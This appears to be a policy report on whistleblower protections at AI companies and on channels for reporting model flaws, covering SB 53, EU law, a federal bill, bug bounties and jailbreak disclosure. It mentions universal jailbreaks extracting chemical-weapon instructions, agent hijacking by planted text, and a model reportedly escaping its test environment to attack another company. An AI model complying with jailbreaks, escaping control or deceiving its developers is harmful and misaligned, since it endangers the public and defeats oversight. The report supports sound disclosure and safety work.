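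The item scores show a fairly consistent weakness in what happens after a report arrives. No company got any marks for measuring how well its system works, having an outsider certify it, or watching for retaliation for 12 months after a case closes. Only Google got any marks for letting people appeal against an outcome. Only Meta got any for training, and it got full marks.

### Meta's non-disparagement agreement

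Meta has the clearest gap between policy and conduct. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. Meta went to arbitration, claiming that she had breached a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

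Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that Meta's policy scored reasonably well but that the company undercut it by enforcing this agreement and stifling dissent in other ways. The survey has no answer from Meta on whether its agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. Meta also scored 0 on whether it states that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

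The dispute is about a memoir, not a report on an AI model, and Wynn-Williams signed the agreement when she left, so it is weak evidence of how Meta treats a current employee who uses the integrity line. But an engineer thinking of leaving over a safety problem may reasonably ask what Meta would want her to sign and what it would do if she later criticised the company.

The track records of the other companies are harder to interpret. At Google, the institute lists an AI engineer who says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, a claim Google disputes, and a sales employee whose whistleblowing claims a judge dismissed. At Alibaba, an employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in 2021. She said the company had already ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager and then her, and also fired ten colleagues who had publicised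 the case. The institute also notes that OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature (the company cited sexual discrimination). Few of these cases involve a report about a dangerous model. The method also favours companies that attract little press coverage, since it misses complaints the press doesn't cover.

### AIWI's campaign for publication

AIWI wants developers to let outsiders judge these systems. It launched its campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington, and more than 35 signatories worldwide have joined. The campaign sets three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and perhaps gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including its scope, procedures and protections. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints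 of retaliation and whistleblower satisfaction.

AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least Level 1. When it rated six companies, only OpenAI had done so and none had reached Level 2. Anthropic has since published its policy on breaches of the RSP, but in January 2026 AIWI was still waiting for xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

AIWI argues in *AI Companies*, the campaign's main statement, that the public has an interest in whether insiders can report risks safely. Employees could study a published policy without having to ask for it, and experts could point out its faults. AIWI adds that such policies contain no trade secrets and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs.

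The argument about employees is probably the strongest. An employee who has to ask HR for the whistleblowing policy may worry that HR will wonder why. Even a policy on the company intranet may not solve this, because she may not trust the company to ignore who opens it.

AIWI's evidence that publication improves results is weaker. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This supports having a channel that people use, but the study didn't compare public policies with private ones. Good management may also explain both the higher number of reports and the lower fines.

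The companies have given almost no reasons for keeping their policies private. In its survey, the institute asks any company with a private policy to explain why it is private. xAI left the explanation blank in 2025. Anthropic said that year that it expected to share more soon, and it did. In 2026, Meta described its policy and pointed to the summary in its code of conduct, but did not explain why the public cannot read the rest. Possible reasons include protecting the people who receive reports from nuisance messages, or a lawyer's reluctance to publish promises that critics could quote. The first problem is easy to solve by redacting the recipients, as Anthropic did.

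### Whether staff know and trust the channels

The best evidence of whether staff trust these channels would be a survey of each company's staff, with a known sample and response rate. The Future of Life Institute treats such a survey as good practice, provided at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence sheets cite no such survey for any of the nine companies.

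AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal channels, and that some suspected a report would be useless or even a trap. In an anonymous survey, one respondent found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. According to one former insider, managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

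These accounts are plausible, but AIWI gives no sample size, percentages or explanation of how it found the participants. People who already distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The findings show that some insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are or whether staff at Google trust their channels more than staff at Meta trust theirs.

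AIWI has also designed a more careful survey of insiders, covering the concerns people might raise, barriers to speaking up and disclosure channels. It plans to screen out impostors by controlling how people are recruited, asking about details that only insiders would know, and checking for contradictory answers. It does not seem to have published results yet. Respondents can decline to name their employer, which protects them but may leave too few answers to compare companies.

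AIWI's collection of six named and 16 anonymous cases from AI and other large technology companies gives a little evidence about how staff use internal channels. AIWI found that in most cases people raised the concern internally first, and usually went outside after the internal attempt had failed. Like the SEC's figures on award recipients, the collection can't show how often internal reporting works.

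Staff also raise concerns without using any formal channel. In The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described discussions in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development. These workers objected to the speed of the whole industry, which a compliance investigator could do little about, so not using the hotlines does not necessarily mean that they distrust them.

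Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who resigned in October 2026, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that the clause forbade criticism of Google forever and had no exemption for protected disclosures. In the 2025 survey, Google had said that its clauses limited only public disclosure and explicitly left people free to report internally or to regulators. If Kirsch is right, that answer was wrong about at least his agreement, unless another document supplied the exemption.

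Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. He posted it publicly on 21 October, the same day another former employee criticised it on the BBC. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, and on 3 November Google said it had removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts. Google may already have been working on the change, possibly because of his disclosure, but his colleagues could still conclude that going public worked faster.

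## What contracts and the law allow staff to report

The lifetime ban on criticism that Andreas Kirsch published in October 2026 embarrassed an AI company, as at least one such clause had before. An employer can use a contract to threaten staff with a lawsuit or the loss of shares if they speak. The law recognises *protected disclosures*, which are reports that an employer may not punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it, and the rules differ considerably between California, the rest of the United States and the European Union.

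### The exit agreements of 2024

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. Few employees would take the same risk, so an agreement like this can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it.

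In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, they argued, because it deals with illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

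- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the gap in the law with the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That could be dangerous without being illegal, and a statute that covers only reports of illegal conduct would not protect an employee who reported it.

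In July, insiders complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. According to Transformer, the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures. The SEC does not seem to have announced a decision on the complaint.

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited any action to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle SEC charges over a statement it had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign. The statement warned that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC had no evidence that KBR had stopped anyone from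 contacting it. If OpenAI's agreements did require permission, their wording alone could have broken the rule, whatever the company intended.

Rule 21F-17 applies to employees, contractors and former staff, but only when they contact the SEC about securities law. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone make a nerve agent has no securities complaint from that concern alone, but she might have one if the company had falsely told investors that it tested every model for this danger. Some AI staff could probably frame their concerns as securities complaints in this way, but they would need a lawyer's advice, and the rule would not help them talk to a journalist or an outside safety organisation.

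### What SB 53 added in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, extended this protection for staff at frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

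SB 53 widened the protection. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so breaking a published safety promise can be illegal. Bommasani and colleagues' example would therefore be a reportable breach in California if the company were large enough and its framework included the step it skipped. The law also lets certain employees report a danger even when nobody has broken a law.

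These are *covered employees*, whom the statute defines as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
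- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack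 or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she does not have to be right. She can report her concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not use a contract to stop her from reporting or retaliate against her if she does.

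The list of recipients is unclear in places. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The first question could matter a great deal to someone who had reported a concern to a senator. The second probably matters little, since the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

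### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and their response. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

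These duties fill some of the gaps in the companies' own policies, such as the lack of board reports at OpenAI and the lack of a promise of feedback in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A covered employee at a large developer in California is entitled to monthly updates regardless of company policy, provided her concern meets SB 53's definitions. But the law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so a monthly message that it is continuing would probably be enough to comply.

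SB 53 also leaves "reasonable" undefined. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company could let its in-house lawyers run the channel, the arrangement that critics disliked in OpenAI's 2024 policy. The company could also choose an executive who might be the subject of a report. The statute does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and limiting the channel to covered employees leaves fewer people to suspect.

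SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the internal channel than for protection against retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but she is protected only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager identified her and punished her.

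An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This would help employees in a case like that of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, because the company would have to produce in court the details it has kept private. Whether those three could use SB 53 is a separate question, because their dispute is over contact with outside organisations.

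The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, all common in whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an employee could recover damages. That is probably correct, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other California laws, but the employee may have to argue the point in court, or in private arbitration if her contract requires it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. The maximum fine for retaliating against the person who pointed out the failure is only $10,000, and Kokotajlo's equity was worth almost 200 times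 that amount.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The employee reports are exempt from public records requests, so this summary may be all that outsiders learn about them. If there are only a few in the first year, the Attorney General may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid revealing who made them.

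### A risk assessor, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a large developer in California has an unreleased model that gives unusually good advice on making a nerve agent. Managers have decided to launch it with a filter that some staff consider weak. Three people know about the test results: the risk assessor who ran the tests, an engineer who maintains the training software and saw the results by chance, and a self-employed contractor who spent two months trying to defeat the filter.

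The risk assessor is almost certainly a covered employee. If she reasonably believes the launch could contribute to an attack that kills or injures more than 50 people, she can write to the Attorney General even if the company has followed every rule. She can also use the anonymous channel and should hear back every month. Her position would be weaker if her concern were that the model could help criminals break into hospital computers. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so she would need to find a breach of SB 53 instead, such as a cyber evaluation that the company promised in its framework and then skipped.

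The engineer's protection depends on whether there has been a breach. If the framework required a test that nobody ran, she can report this under section 1102.5 to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company followed its framework but made a reckless decision, she is probably unprotected unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks it might. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they are in some sense addressing the risk that an outsider will steal the weights. An engineer who maintains training software has a weaker argument.

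She may have another option after the launch. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and it must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. If the filter is described as strong in the summary but the tests show otherwise, she has a breach to report, although the public can already use the model by then. Before the launch, the most practical step may be to tell the risk assessor, who has more freedom to report the matter outside the company.

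The contractor has the least protection. California's Labor Code covers employees, not contractors, although a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee. Unless a court does so, SB 53 does not protect him if the developer ends his contract, and his non-disclosure agreement may forbid him to discuss the results. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but he might not be able to enforce it in court. New York law would probably protect him better, since it covers contractors and applies to reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking.

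| Person | Danger that breaks no law | Breach of SB 53 | Anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessor | Protected, if she reasonably believes it meets the catastrophic threshold | Protected | Yes, with monthly updates |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Probably not protected | Protected under section 1102.5 | The company may not give her access |
| Self-employed contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee | Not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee | No right to use it |

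### Arguments over SB 53's limits

Critics object most often to how few people can report a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, add that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. These organisations may be best placed to notice a problem, since they do not depend on the developer as its employees do. Yet a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, that the developer has ignored their findings.

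One argument for narrower protection is that the people responsible for assessing risks are likely to make better-informed reports than colleagues who see only part of a result. All employees can also still report a breach. Bommasani and colleagues note that protecting contractors and other third parties may require extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. That extra work seems a weak reason to leave out evaluators, at least for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

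Another objection is that the threshold is too high and too hard to apply. Luskin writes that no earlier whistleblower law had definitions like these, and contrasts them with the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law that sets no minimum sum for protection against retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold as worded. A risk of hundreds of deaths might not meet it either if they occurred separately, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

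Luskin goes further, probably too far, in describing the burden on whistleblowers as nearly impossible to meet. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, a test that the Institute for Law & AI considers favourable to whistleblowers, and nobody could expect her to forecast casualties accurately. An estimate of more than 50 casualties is easy to defend for chemical or biological weapons. The threshold is harder to apply to dangers that build up gradually or that nobody knows how to measure, and an employee who isn't sure whether her concern meets it may say nothing.

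Ganz and Koch are more concerned about who has to do the reporting. They argue that SB 53 leaves individual employees to report a specific danger in a released model, at risk to their careers, while the developer mostly has to report incidents only after harm has occurred. They also cite an AIWI survey, without giving the number of respondents, in which everyone who answered from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

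They are fairly hopeful that California could shift the burden back. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, and they argue that the state's Office of Emergency Services could require detailed risk assessments from developers instead of letting them write their own. The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers to submit summaries of certain assessments, but it does not clearly let the office decide what the assessments must contain. Requiring more detail may therefore need new legislation.

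Even a well-informed Attorney General might not be able to do much about a danger that breaks no law, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. The risk assessor could make a fully protected report about the nerve agent, and the company could still launch the model. SB 53 does not explicitly protect her if she then goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

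### The EU Directive and going to the press

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than SB 53. It protects employees, the self-employed, contractors' staff, job applicants and former workers. It can also protect a whistleblower's relatives who could face retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that SB 53's failure to protect relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

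Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, private employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also report directly to a public authority. Member states implement the Directive through their own laws, so the details vary by country.

From 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act is due to extend the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act itself. The Directive, like California's general statute, covers breaches of law, but the AI Act may still ease the Right to Warn problem because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may be breaking that duty, and an employee who reports it does not have to show that more than 50 people could die.

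The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches securely, and anonymously if they prefer. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might turn to Europe if their own government lacks expertise, but doing so carries risks. The tool can help hide a reporter's identity, but an engineer fired in San Francisco probably can't use European employment law to get her job back. The AI Office is also not among the recipients that SB 53 lists.

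The Directive also protects some people who go public, including to the press. Someone who does so must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and one of these conditions must apply:

- she has already reported to an authority, either directly or after trying internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit (usually three months, or six in justified cases);
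- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

If the risk assessor worked in Paris and the launch were next week, she could argue that the danger was imminent and speak to a newspaper at once, provided she reasonably believed that the launch would break the AI Act. If she had found only a late document, she would normally have to report it to an authority and wait before going to the press. These rules come close to the fourth commitment in the Right to Warn letter, but European law can bind a company that never agreed to it.

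Google DeepMind's staff in London come under British law instead. Transformer suggests that much of the Directive still applies in the United Kingdom, but the deadline for adopting it into national law was December 2021, after the country had left the EU. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the danger does not involve a breach of law.

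### The federal bill in Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create one. Its sponsors are three Republicans, led by Senator Chuck Grassley, and three Democrats. Grassley's case for the bill starts from the same contracts as the Right to Warn letter. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he chairs, refers to the chilling effect of AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements.

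The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their job and twice the pay they had lost. The company could not use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep the dispute out of court.

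The federal bill's phrase "substantial and specific" is nearly identical to SB 53's wording, but the bill does not require the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and her co-authors use OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to illustrate why this broader protection is needed. Suppose an employee had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test environment and attack another company, and had warned the government. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would only have to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific.

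Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that it is less clear whether a public health test would cover dangers such as AI persuasion. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill offers no financial rewards, unlike the SEC's programme. Someone in Kokotajlo's position might therefore still lose more by speaking out than they could recover under the law.

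The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object, but it was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defence bill at the same time as defence spending.

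Other proposals could change staff protections in California. The draft Great American AI Act includes its own whistleblower protections. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks on a separate measure that would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so staff could lose some of its protections if Congress passed such a measure without replacing them. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

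*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

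## How outside researchers and users report flaws

Outside researchers don't risk losing a job at the developer, but they can still get into legal trouble. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a developer's terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which a tester may need. Some developers therefore offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within set rules. These promises, like the payments and deadlines, mostly apply to software faults. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous answers usually has less protection and less idea of what will happen to the report.

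Reporting a software fault can go smoothly. Researchers at the startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems as part of OpenAI's bug bounty, Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. They got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository. They proposed a change to the code to prove they had access, left sensitive information alone and reported their findings. OpenAI then reviewed its security and fixed the vulnerabilities.

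### Finding the right address

A researcher with a software vulnerability can find the right address fairly quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a standard contact file on their websites. OpenAI's file directs security reports to Bugcrowd and Anthropic's directs them to HackerOne, two companies that run bug bounties for others. Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme but left a notice there linking to the new one.

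The academic who found the stage-play trick would have more difficulty. OpenAI does not accept such reports through its security bounty, so he should use a form for feedback on model behaviour. Anthropic gives two addresses for reporting jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a "usersafety" address, while its bug bounty rules of May 2026 give a "modelbugbounty" address. Anthropic was still listing the older address in July 2026. Either mailbox may work, but he cannot tell which one the right team reads.

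*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from any disclosure programmes they have. These programmes concentrate on conventional security problems, such as theft of company data, access to other people's accounts and faults in authentication. Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They do not discuss the programmes' safe harbour terms or response times, and they name no other reporting route at Meta.

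xAI directs model issues to a general safety mailbox. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. One email is not much to judge a company by, and xAI may have acted on it without replying. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the flaw is still there.

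Google relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button, which let them label an answer as unsafe, and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button gave them no acknowledgement and no way to track the report, and Google warns that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. They could use either tool to complain about one answer, but not to explain a method that works on many questions.

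Users of other chatbots have similar tools. In ChatGPT, a user can press thumbs-down and choose "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form and separate steps for reporting advertisements, shared conversations and custom chatbots. It states no response time for any of these. Anthropic told users in an older version of its help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, that a thumbs-down would send a report to its Trust and Safety team. These buttons suit someone who wants to report a single bad answer quickly. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California, though a harmful answer alone would rarely qualify.

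### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI has three bounties. The Security Bug Bounty covers vulnerabilities in its products and systems. In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Most of these involve *agents*, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by using a web browser. For example, a researcher might show that an outsider's text can take over someone's agent and make it leak private information. The Safety Bug Bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around its account restrictions.

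The Safety Bug Bounty also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear, separate remedy. The academic could argue that working instructions for a toxic gas meet the first condition, but he would struggle to show a separate remedy.

OpenAI's remaining bounty is for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards. OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is similar and offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants receive the questions and free access to a version of the latest model for testing.

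Barton-Cooper and Gleave say both programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own descriptions mention only biology. The academic's finding about toxic gas would therefore probably not qualify, even if his trick were universal.

Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, that help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme does not pay for reports. The table lists the terms of the other main routes, as the two companies describe them.

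| Route | In scope | Main exclusions | Confidentiality | Safe harbour | Stated response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software and system vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and false answers without a security effect | Until OpenAI authorises release, with a target of 90 days | Yes | "Prompt", with no number of days |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful acts by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, with case-by-case exceptions | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
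| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Other jailbreaks | NDA | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI model behaviour form | Jailbreaks and other model issues | Software vulnerabilities | None stated | Yes, for research that follows the security bounty's rules | None stated |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes | Acknowledgement within 3 business days |
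| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Other jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities | NDA, even after a fix | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic safety mailboxes | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Software vulnerabilities | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The safe harbours leave much to the developer's judgement. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. It does not promise to leave the researcher's account open. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so the promise may not protect jailbreakers from legal action. OpenAI is clearer on this point. Its safe harbour covers research on model issues if the researcher follows the bounty's rules.

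### Why a harmful answer is hard to handle as a bug

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per security report, with the steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration. If several people report the same one, Anthropic pays only the first person whose report it can fully reproduce. OpenAI bases its initial severity ratings on Bugcrowd's standard scale and promises a detailed explanation if it lowers a rating.

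Flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce because a model can respond differently to the same request. OpenAI requires anyone who reports a hijacked agent to be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. This threshold keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes a failure that occurs one time in ten, which an agent with millions of users would produce constantly.

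The reporter and the developer may also disagree about how much harm an answer could do. OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that only make a model rude or reveal information anyone could find with a search engine. Instructions for making a toxic gas might alarm the academic, while a chemist at OpenAI might recognise them from a textbook. Both reactions would be reasonable, and deciding between them takes expert knowledge that a software security team probably doesn't have.

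Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak on:

- how far the model takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could discover the technique.

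The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic can raise the level at its discretion but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a jailbreak that tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find Log4Shell, but the same jailbreak would score 0 now that every security scanner detects it. A developer therefore can't assess a jailbreak without knowing what other tools attackers can use.

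If a trusted reporter keeps a technique confidential, it can score 0 on this scale for ease of discovery, which lowers its total. The lower total makes sense as a measure of present danger, but the developer might then put off fixing the flaw, and someone else could discover the technique in the meantime.

Unlike a software fault, a harmful answer may have no single faulty line of code to correct, because a model's behaviour depends on weights that training has adjusted together. OpenAI says it keeps model safety issues out of its security bounty because they are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly and often need substantial research. Google takes much the same view.

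Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, at least about how long a fix takes. They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both sides could be right, since a developer may be able to block a known technique quickly but still need years of research to make the model refuse reliably.

Blocking a jailbreak has a drawback even when it can be done quickly. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect and stop dangerous requests. Stricter classifiers catch more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose stricter settings than before and accepted more of these mistaken refusals. A developer may therefore leave a minor jailbreak alone, which the person who reported it could easily mistake for indifference.

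### Payment and publication

OpenAI pays the most for conventional security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. Before bonuses, OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that a researcher could earn $171,925 for an exceptional flaw with bonuses of 30% for testing a recent feature and 15% for a high-quality report, plus a top-tier loyalty bonus.

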